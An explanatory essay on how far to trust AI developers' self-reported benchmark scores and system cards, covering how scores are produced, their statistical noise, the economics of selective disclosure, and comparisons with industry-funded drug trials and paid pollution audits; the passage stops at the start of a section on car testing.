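# How far to trust AI developers' own benchmark scores and system cards

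## How a benchmark score is produced and published

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Someone gives the tasks to a model, applies the rule and reports the result as a single number, usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish dozens of these numbers when they release a new language model, and they measure many of them themselves. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) collected scores for 34 models from ten companies and noted that developers report most scores for leading models themselves, and that independent checks follow weeks to months later. Most of the scores available on release day therefore often come from the developer.

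A developer-reported score is a benchmark result that the company selling the model measured and published. An independent score is a result on the same benchmark from an organization that does not sell the model. How far a reader should trust a developer-reported score depends partly on how much the developer can influence it, and even a simple test leaves a fair amount of room for that.

### From a question to a percentage

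GPQA Diamond is among the simplest current benchmarks. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so blind guessing yields 25%. The questions come from a pool of 448 written by domain experts. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that the Diamond subset keeps only the questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and the majority of skilled non-experts got wrong. The non-experts could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The benchmark's creators make all of these decisions. They are usually academics or a non-profit organisation, though AI developers also write their own tests.

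The tester then writes the prompt, the text that wraps each question. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, includes a prompt in its *GPQA* documentation that tells the model to reply with only the word "ANSWER" and one letter. Other testers ask the model to think step by step first. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared how four public software libraries run GPQA and found a different prompt in each. The libraries' default temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are, ranged from 0 to 1.

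The tester also sets the reasoning effort, which controls how much computation the model may use on a question. The tester supplies the harness too, which is the software that determines the model's tools, memory, prompts and limits. On GPQA Diamond, the harness does little more than give the model each question and collect its answer. It does far more on tests where the model has to act, such as by editing files or clicking through a website, and the choice of harness can change scores on those tests by many percentage points.

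A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets and how they are counted. According to its benchmarking guide, Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and averages the results. A tester can instead give the model several tries and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds, which is a much easier standard. In its September 2026 launch post for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model solved 88.0% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, so a headline could accurately cite either figure.

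A program grades each reply by looking for the letter of the answer. If the program is strict, a right answer in the wrong format earns nothing. Epoch AI measured three older models at 13% to 15% on GPQA Diamond, well below what guessing would earn, because the models did not follow the format. The benchmark comes with the correct answers, but the tester writes or adapts the grading program. The tester then averages the marks to get the score.

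### The tests that fill launch tables

Coding tests in the SWE-bench family use real software projects. Each item starts from a problem that programmers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub and have since fixed. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to fix the problem itself. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken, and the model passes only if every test passes (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such items that remained after software engineers screened 1,699. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) introduced a harder successor from the company Scale AI, with 1,865 items from 41 projects.

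Testers can even decide how many items to use. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, some of the benchmark's 500 tasks do not run reliably on every computer system, so Epoch AI uses 484 of them, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Epoch AI also cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history, where a model could otherwise find the human-written fix.

Terminal-Bench covers work at a computer's command line, from configuring networks to analysing data. Its makers give each task its own sealed-off software environment, a human-verified solution, and tests that check the result. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks and allows eight hours for each. The public leaderboard lists each model with its harness. In the entry "GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex)", for example, the harness is Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

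OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer as an office worker would. In one task from the second version, the model files an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records, and a new email changes the task partway through. XLANG Lab and its collaborators report in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) that the median of the 108 tasks takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. They grade each task against about 27 checkpoints, so a system can be scored on full completion or with partial credit. The strongest system they tested completed 20.6% of tasks in full and scored 54.8% with partial credit. OpenAI gives the partial-credit score in its launch table for GPT-6 Astra (72.6%, on a subset that works offline), whereas Epoch AI charts full completion, so their figures are not directly comparable.

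Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a collection of 338 original problems by professional mathematicians. A typical problem would take a researcher in the relevant field hours. The 43 hardest form a separate section, Tier 4. The model may run Python code as it works, and it submits an answer that a program can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

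ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, requires a model to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all the games, but The Decoder reported that every leading model the foundation tested at release scored below 1%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is a typical human's number of moves divided by the model's, squared, so a model that needs 20 moves where the human needed 10 earns 25%. Because the score depends on the number of moves and later levels carry more weight, a score of 50% does not mean that the model beat half the games.

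### How much of a score is luck

Suppose the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond are a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. Another draw would have suited a given model slightly better or worse, and its score would have moved even though the model had not changed. The standard error is the typical size of that movement. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who works at Anthropic, gives the formula for questions with only right and wrong answers:

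standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 85% on GPQA Diamond, p(1 − p) is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Dividing by the test's 198 questions gives 0.000644, and the square root of that is 0.0254, or about 2.5 percentage points. When Epoch AI checked developers' GPQA figures, it put the standard error at 2.6 points for a model that scored 84.8%. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a score of 85% on this test is compatible with an underlying ability of anywhere from 80% to 90%.

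Most of the tests above are no larger, and several are a good deal smaller.

| Test | Items | Standard error at a score of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.6 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.5 points |
| OSWorld 2.0, full completion | 108 | 3.4 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 4.4 points |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, private problems | 41 | 5.6 points |

Companies often run a test several times and average the results. A score varies because the model may answer the same question differently on different tries, and because the test contains only a limited sample of possible questions. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the first source of variation. Miller gives an example in which question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Running each question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of runs can cut it by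 more than two-thirds, which would leave the standard error at 58% of its single-run value.

Comparisons between models are a little more precise than the table suggests. When two models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, the difference between their scores is less noisy than it would be if each had answered a separate set of questions. Calculating how much less noisy requires the results for each question, and launch tables generally show only the totals.

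Random variation between runs also makes it hard to measure how the tester's choices affect a score. Epoch AI ran one of OpenAI's openly available models on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and the averages ranged from 74% to 80%. Runs with identical settings varied about as much, so the range may not be an effect of the prompt or temperature.

A standard error measures only chance variation in a score. It does not account for errors in the answer key or for test questions that appeared in the model's training data.

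### Where the score appears and who uses it

The developer then decides whether to publish the score, which rivals' scores to show beside it, and what rule to use for selecting the reported scores. For the GPT-6 Astra table, OpenAI reported the maximum score at any effort setting. That is a reasonable way to show a model's best performance, but on a small test the highest of several results also tends to be a lucky one. OpenAI ran its own models in a research environment or through its API, and cautioned that the consumer version of ChatGPT may give slightly different output. It took some rivals' scores from public leaderboards and measured others itself.

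The choice of which benchmarks to report also matters. In July 2024, AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan pointed out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four. Choosing results to publish because they are favourable is selective reporting, even if the results are true, and nobody can detect it by checking the published scores.

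The headline table appears in the launch post, the public announcement of the model. This post is partly an advertisement. OpenAI's post for GPT-6 Astra, for example, includes customer testimonials and prices alongside the scores. Buyers use such scores to choose a model and, as Chan observed, to decide which company is ahead. Investors see them in the business press. Fortune (2025) quoted GPT-5.2's 55.6% on SWE-Bench Pro in a story about whether OpenAI was falling behind Google and Anthropic, and The Next Web (2026) published the main GPT-6 Astra figures within about a day of the launch.

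A system card is the longer document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. It is more useful to regulators and outside safety researchers than the launch post, because it describes what the company checked before release. The two overlap; for example, OpenAI said in its GPT-6 Astra launch post that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and referred readers to the system card for details.

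The developer's own safety staff also depend on the scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that accurate measurement matters for decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A score that is too low could lead the company to underestimate that danger. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly because flaws in the original SWE-bench could make models look less capable than they were. The same coding score can therefore be used to market a model, which tempts the developer to overstate it, and to assess the model's danger, where a low score would be more convenient.

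### Three ways a score can mislead

People who distrust a developer-reported score often run together three complaints that call for different evidence.

One possible problem with a published score is that it is false, either because the company never obtained it or because it made a mistake in producing it. Chan thought that outright fraud was rare and that specific claims about benchmark results were almost always correct. Anyone with access to the model can check a score by repeating the test under the same conditions. OpenAI published a score of 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, lists scores of 96.1% and 96.3% at two effort settings on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page. OpenAI's number is therefore real, though there may be other problems with it.

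A score can also be accurate but come from unusual test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves, and 62.7% with the standard harness that the benchmark's makers apply to every company's models. OpenAI put the higher score in its table, with a footnote about the changed settings, which it says better match real-world performance. OpenAI may be right, and a customer who will use the model with those features has good reason to care about the higher score. But someone comparing models from several companies needs scores from the same harness. Rerunning the test does little to check such a score unless the tester knows which conditions the developer used.

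The last complaint is that the test itself can be faulty. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, meaning that their instructions or grading cause correct work to be rejected or incomplete work to be accepted. A developer can run such a test honestly and under ordinary conditions and still publish a score that is a poor measure of how well the model writes software. An independent laboratory that reruns the test will get much the same score, so the fault is found only when somebody reads the tasks.

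## What economic theory predicts when a seller reports its own tests

A company that publishes its own test results knows more about its product than its buyers do. In the early 1980s, economists worked out what such a seller will reveal and how a sensible buyer should interpret it. Their basic finding was that, under certain conditions, a seller will publish even a bad result that it has every reason to hide. AI developers only partly meet those conditions.

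### Why silence can give a seller away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it at no cost. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but may not lie. In one example, the seller has a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller gives no number, the buyer can conclude the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by stating "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer can take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

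Benchmark scores can work the same way. Suppose five developers have run the same test and scored 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. Buyers know that all five ran it and know the spread of scores, but not who got which, and they pay according to the score they expect. If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average score of 70 from every developer and pay each the same price. The developers at 80 and 90 can get a higher price by publishing. Once they do, the remaining scores are 50, 60 and 70, so buyers expect 60 from any developer that hasn't published. The developer at 70 therefore publishes, the expectation drops to 55, and the developer at 60 publishes too. Only the developer at 50 has nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers can infer its score because every other developer has published.

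Economists call it unravelling when sellers disclose their products' quality without a law forcing them to. It requires only a ban on lying. Grossman showed that even a monopolist will disclose, because buyers don't need a rival's figures to assume the worst quality that fits what the seller has disclosed.

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom got the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but cannot misreport them. He also explained that for the result to hold, the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

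Milgrom then solved a version closer to a launch table, in which the buyer has time for only some of the results. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each omitted result is no better than the worst one shown. A buyer reading a launch table with ten rows would assume that the model did no better on the missing tests than on its weakest published row. But the buyer still has to know how many results exist. Milgrom suggested that others study the case where the buyer can't check that number.

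### When buyers do not know which tests the seller ran

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not harm their business. Smith explains one answer in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. Some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so the market can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

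If each of the five developers had only an even chance of having run the test, the silent group would include untested models, which average 70, as well as the developers that scored 50 and 60. Buyers who work this out would expect about 66 from a silent developer. The developer at 70 would still publish, but the one at 50 would gain 16 points in buyers' estimates by staying silent. If buyers were instead 90% sure that a developer had run the test, they would expect only 57 from a silent one, so the developer at 60 would publish and only the one at 50 would stay silent.

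A missing score is therefore most informative when everyone assumes the company ran the test. Chan had good reason to be suspicious when he noticed that the standard benchmarks were missing from the GPT-4o announcement, because companies rarely skip such tests on a new leading model. A missing score on a new or obscure benchmark is much less informative. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, showed that firms withhold less information as investors become more likely to know whether the firms have it. By that logic, a developer that published a list of every benchmark it had run, even without the scores, would put itself under pressure to publish the scores too.

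Unravelling also stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 50 to 90 and publishing costs a seller the equivalent of 5 points. Every seller below 60 then stays silent. Typing a number into a table takes almost no effort, but competitors may learn something useful from it, and Smith's slides include that as a disclosure cost too.

### Readers who are not suspicious enough

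Unravelling also requires buyers to assume the worst when a seller discloses nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a laboratory game in which a sender chose what private information to disclose and a receiver had to act on the disclosure. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were too trusting about undisclosed information, at least when they got no repeated feedback.

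The unravelling stops if readers trust silent developers even a little too much. Suppose all five developers ran the test and everyone knows it, but readers assume a silent developer scored 65 when they should assume 50. The developers that scored 50 and 60 then both look better if they don't report their scores.

A simple game is quite different from a software purchase, and a professional buyer may be warier than the average participant. But the point about feedback probably applies to benchmark scores too. Readers of launch tables can learn from past omissions only if they find out what the missing scores were, which usually requires someone other than the developer to run the test.

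### When the seller picks the test

In the *agrégation*, the French examination for teaching posts, candidates draw two subjects and choose which one to answer. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) finds that such a choice often does not leave the examiner worse informed.

Suppose 20 tests measure the same ability, each with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 3 points, and a developer publishes only the test on which its model did best. The best of the 20 results will be 5.6 points too high on average. But it varies by only about 1.6 points around that average, compared with 3 points for a single test. A reader who knows that the developer chose from 20 tests can therefore subtract 5.6 points and get a better estimate than one randomly chosen test would give.

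This depends on the shape of the errors and on the reader knowing how many tests the developer ran. Di Tillio and colleagues proved that selection helps the reader when errors follow a normal curve and hurts when they follow an exponential one, where large upward flukes are more common. If the developer chose from five tests, the right deduction is 3.5 points, and a reader who deducts nothing overrates the model by that much. In a 2018 version of the paper, the same economists noted that uncertainty about the number of tests tends to harm the reader. Publishing the best of several runs on a single test raises the same problem.

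A developer may also follow a different rule and publish every result that beats a rival's, and only those. Suppose its new model is exactly as good as the rival's, and it runs both on 20 tests. Suppose also that each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, as a score of 85% on GPQA Diamond does. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard error of 2.5 × √2, or about 3.5 points. Any difference in scores is due to chance, so the developer can expect ten wins, by an average of 2.8 points, and has a 98% chance of at least six. If it gets ten and reports them accurately, a reader who thinks those were the only tests will calculate that a model no better than its rival had a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten.

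The table would look much the same if the model were somewhat better or worse than its rival:

| True difference from the rival | Expected wins in 20 tests | Average margin of the published wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points better | 14.3 | 3.7 points |
| None | 10 | 2.8 points |
| 2 points worse | 5.7 | 2.2 points |

The published margins differ by only a point or so. Most of the information is in the share of tests won, which a reader can't work out without knowing about the losses. This fits another result from Di Tillio and colleagues. When errors are normally distributed, showing a reader only results above some bar makes each result less informative, and raising the bar reduces the information further.

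On real benchmarks, a model that is good at programming will tend to win several coding tests together, and some wins reflect real strengths. But leading models are often close enough for the choice of tests to affect their ranking. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared up to 20 top models on each of ten public leaderboards, covering language, vision, audio and other fields. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better average had a lead of meaningful size, won more than 60% of the tasks, and would stay ahead without the fifth of the tasks that helped it most. In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one check. On MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models, where companies compete for headlines.

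### How far a reported gain should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. In terms of odds, it reads:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the gain is real) / (chance of the report if it is not)

Suppose a reader is 30% confident (odds of 0.43) that a new model is better than its predecessor at some kind of work. The developer then reports a 6-point gain on a test of that work. Assume that a better model would show such a gain on any one test 80% of the time, and an equally good one 5% of the time. If the developer committed to a single test in advance, the result multiplies the odds by 80/5, or 16. That raises them to 6.9, so the reader should now be 87% confident.

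A developer that runs several tests can report any one that shows a gain. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of showing a spurious gain, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

| Tests the developer could choose from | Chance of the report if the gain is real | Chance if it is not | Reader's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 87% |
| 5 | over 99% | 23% | 65% |
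| 20 | almost 100% | 64% | 40% |

The same sentence in a launch post can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how many tests the developer had. A reader who thinks one test and 20 tests are equally likely should arrive at 53%. That is well below the midpoint between 87% (one test) and 40% (20 tests), because a developer with 20 tests is much more likely to have a gain to report.

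These figures assume that the tests are independent. If they overlap heavily, 20 tests give the developer fewer than 20 separate chances at a lucky result, and the discount should be smaller. The figures also depend on how confident the reader was beforehand. A reader who had good reason to expect an improvement, perhaps because the last several models all brought one, needs less evidence to believe it.

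### Claims that nobody can check

Everything so far assumes that a buyer can catch a lie. Grossman contrasted checkable facts, such as a diamond's weight, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* likewise divides most theoretical work on direct communication into two traditions, one in which the informed party can withhold information but not lie, and one in which it can say anything.

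The second tradition began with *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, the informed party reveals only a range that contains the truth, and communication can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. Suppose, for example, that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an adviser wants the buyer to rate each product 10 points above its true quality. The buyer can't believe exact figures, because the adviser would inflate them. But the buyer can believe two messages, "below 30" and "above 30", and takes them to mean 15 and 65 on average. An adviser whose product is worth exactly 30 would like a rating of 40, which is halfway between those averages, so neither message is better for the adviser than the other. If the adviser wanted only 2 extra points, the messages could credibly distinguish up to five ranges. If the adviser wanted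 25 or more, they could convey nothing. The same is true for a seller who wants the highest rating possible, whatever the truth.

Outsiders can check a public benchmark score, like the diamond's weight, if the model is on general sale and the developer discloses the harness and settings. A slogan such as "our most capable model yet" is closer to the doctor's boast. Scores on a company's private benchmarks fall in between. Chan observed in 2024 that companies very commonly emphasised such tests. Outsiders can't rerun them, but the scores still deserve more weight than a slogan because a company that made them up would risk leaks from its own staff and legal penalties.

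### When a low score is the convenient one

If a model scores high on a test of whether it can help with weapons or hacking, the company may have to add costly safeguards or delay the release. On these tests, readers should therefore be more suspicious of low scores than high ones. They should assume that an unreported test produced a high score, and ask how hard the company tried to get a high score on the tests it did report.

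Chan described a possible example. OpenAI tested whether access to GPT-4 helped experts and students with five stages of making a biological weapon. With the model, experts did better at all five stages and students at three. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate hypotheses, applied a standard correction that made the threshold for statistical significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. Chan argued that the stages were parts of a single task, and that adding them together gave a significant effect. The correction is a normal precaution against false alarms, and his account doesn't prove a motive. But the correction is poorly suited to a safety test, where missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

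A small study that finds "no significant effect" should reassure readers only a little. Suppose a reader is 30% confident that a model gives dangerous help, and the study has a 40% chance of detecting that help if it exists and a 5% false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the finding should lower the reader's confidence to 21%. If the significance threshold is five times stricter, the study's chance of detecting real help falls to about 18%, and the same finding should lower confidence only to 26%.

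A developer might also exaggerate a hazard to advertise, since a frightening score can persuade investors and customers that the company has built something powerful. That motive is harder to establish, because a company that publishes an alarming result may simply be reporting what it found. The incentives to exaggerate and to downplay a hazard can conflict within a single release, which gives readers a useful check. A company that boasts of its model's skill at finding software flaws will struggle to argue elsewhere that the model is of little use to hackers.

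### What holds sellers back

Developers release models repeatedly, so lying about one can reduce their profits from later ones. Klein and Leffler (1981) built the classic economic model of this incentive in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarised it as saying that sellers keep quality high to protect the profits they expect from future prices above their costs.

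Suppose an invented score would earn a company an extra $10 million now, and exposure would cost it $5 million on every later launch. If the company discounts future losses by 10% per launch, they total $45 million in today's terms, and lying pays only if the chance of exposure is below 22%. A company that doubts it will last long may discount them by 50% per launch. Its future losses then total only $5 million, so lying pays even if exposure is certain.

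A developer's concern for its reputation deters false scores much more than omitted tests, because outsiders can expose a false score by rerunning the test but have no evidence of a test that was left out. That fits Chan's view that outright fraud is rare but headline claims often mislead.

The disclosure models may also underestimate how often sellers reveal bad news. Smith's slides cite work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that such models could not explain how often company managers volunteer disappointing forecasts. Managers may want a reputation for openness, or may fear lawsuits if bad news emerges late. AI developers sometimes volunteer bad news too. OpenAI, for example, wrote in its GPT-6 Astra launch post that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor.

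Rivals and outside testers can publish results that a developer leaves out. Competitors have an incentive to publish the tests they win, which are often the ones the developer omitted. A poor score from an outsider may also prompt the developer to release a better one of its own. Jung and Kwon (1988) studied this pattern in company news in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. When investors learn bad news independently, managers may release information showing that it is less bad than feared, which reveals that they had been withholding that information. This pressure depends on outsiders being free to publish, and an evaluator paid by the tested firm may not be.

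Customers have the strongest remedy because they can run their own tests. Chan suggested that they keep a set of representative problems that current models can't solve and try each new model on it. The developer didn't choose those problems and can't withhold the results, so a gain on them deserves about the 87% confidence of the single-test case above. For buyers who can't judge quality in advance, Grossman's answer was a full warranty against some failure that both sides can observe. This protects the buyer whatever the product's quality. Buyers should distrust a seller who offers less, so sellers of both good and poor products end up offering it. An AI developer could offer something similar by charging only for tasks its model completes.

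## What happened in other industries where sellers paid for the tests

Economic theory predicts which way a seller's control over testing will push the published results, but not how far. Researchers have measured the effect in drug trials, pollution audits and car testing, where companies also run or pay for their own tests. The comparison with AI is imperfect, mainly because an outsider can repeat an AI test far more easily than a drug trial.

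### Drug trials

In its 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 75 papers on whether industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices reach different results from other studies. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 in 100 industry-funded ones would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51), though Cochrane considered that evidence weaker. Their conclusions agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did. If AI developers' launch posts follow the same pattern, the written claims in them deserve more suspicion than the tables of scores.

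Sloppy methods do not seem to be the reason. Reviewers normally check whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, kept track of those who dropped out, and reported the outcomes they had planned to. Industry-funded studies did about as well as others on these checks, and better on blinding, which means hiding who is getting which treatment. Cochrane concluded that the standard checks could not explain the difference. Similarly, a launch post could give the harness, reasoning effort and number of runs for every score and still present a flattering selection.

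*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding, and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding. But these high rates alone don't prove bias, because companies may pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to believe in, or compare them with weak competitors.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor, for example, did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, Oostrom found that a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when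 its manufacturer was involved.

| Measure | Average in the sample | Increase when the manufacturer was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage over the weakest treatment or placebo | 0.35 standard deviations | 0.17 standard deviations |
| Chance of a statistically significant advantage | 24% | 10 points |
| Chance of being the best treatment in the trial | 39% | 28 points |

The antidepressant trials drive this result. The antipsychotic trials were too few to show a clear effect on their own.

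Oostrom found little sign that companies had rigged the design of their trials. Measurable differences in dose, length and patients explained about 4% of the effect, although that estimate is very imprecise. Most of the effect seems to come from trials going unpublished. Oostrom's data included results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If the missing trials resembled the 77 unpublished ones that Oostrom found, adding them would shrink the effect by between half and nine-tenths, depending on how many are missing. This rough calculation suggests that selective reporting can cause most of the bias even when each published trial is accurate.

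Drug makers can benefit from hiding trials because results vary by chance from one trial to the next. The average treatment group in Oostrom's sample had 100 patients. With groups of that size, if 47% of patients improve on a drug and 31% improve on a placebo, the 16-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so honest trials of the same drug can produce very different results. Rerunning GPQA Diamond on the same model changes the score much less, because the questions stay the same. An AI developer therefore probably gains less from hiding reruns of one benchmark than from choosing which benchmarks to publish.

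Outsiders can also check an AI developer's work by rerunning a public benchmark, which costs a tiny fraction of what a late-stage clinical trial does. Oostrom cites an average cost of $35 million for such a trial, which few independent researchers can afford.

### Announcing the test in advance

In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. To register a trial, researchers state publicly what it will measure and which measurement is the primary outcome, the one that decides whether the treatment worked. Registration makes it possible to spot trials whose results were never published, and it stops researchers from choosing the most flattering outcome afterwards.

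Some publicly funded trials adopted the practice earlier. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones.

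In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If they had been free to pick their main outcome after seeing the data, they could have reported a success in about half of the trials, not far from the earlier rate.

That is suggestive, but Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Other things also changed around 2000, when registration began in their sample. They could rule out some other explanations. For example, the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparisons were probably not responsible. But routine heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the Institute had become more involved in running the trials.

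Evidence from psychiatric drugs supports the same conclusion. Oostrom found that the advantage of sponsored drugs shrank after the journals' 2005 rule and was smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Again, other things were changing, including a 2007 US law that required companies to report the results of many trials. However, Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half complied and notes that the government had never fined anyone for failing to.

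An AI developer could likewise announce which benchmarks it will report for its next model, and with what harness, reasoning effort and number of runs. But this would be less convincing than a trial registration, because the developer can privately run a public benchmark and see the score before announcing the test, while a drug company can't know a trial's result before enrolling any patients. Advance registration would therefore be most convincing if the test were held out, so that the developer had never seen its items, or if the developer committed to the same benchmarks for several future models.

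A long commitment to a fixed list of tests also has a problem, because AI benchmarks quickly stop being useful. SWE-bench Verified was about two years old when OpenAI argued that it no longer measured leading models' coding ability. A developer would have to replace such tests, and each replacement would give it another chance to choose a favourable one.

### Auditors hired by the companies they audit

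Paying an outsider to do the testing may not help much if the company chooses the outsider. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories had to choose and pay a certified audit firm to measure their emissions each year. The rules looked strict, since the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that when plants paid for their own audits, the reports were largely unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

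The economists and the regulator ran an experiment on 473 plants. For two years, a randomly chosen half had to use an auditor that the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of the results. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

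Near the end, the engineers also remeasured pollution at some of the other plants. About 29% of readings from the ordinary audits falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. The drop can't be due to better auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one.

Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. For airborne particles, the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit was as follows:

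| System | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central pay and spot checks | 39% | 14% |

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of plants' readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

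Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they did not randomise the bonus itself. They also warn that the gains might fade over time if the engineers doing the spot checks began to collude with the auditors.

An AI evaluator that depends on developers for future contracts has a similar conflict of interest, so some people have proposed pooled funding for AI testing too. Spot checks are easier for AI than for factories. The engineers in Gujarat typically arrived about ten days after the auditor, by which time a plant's emissions could have changed, whereas a fixed version of a model can be tested again at any time. But honest audits led factories to change their behaviour because the regulator was willing to punish them. A disappointing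 coding score brings no such penalty, so it can influence a developer only through customers and investors.

The cluster of readings just below the limit is most relevant to safety tests, where a developer can have the same motive as a Gujarati factory to get a result slightly below a threshold. Outsiders with limited time should first recheck results just below such a threshold.

### Cars that did better in the laboratory

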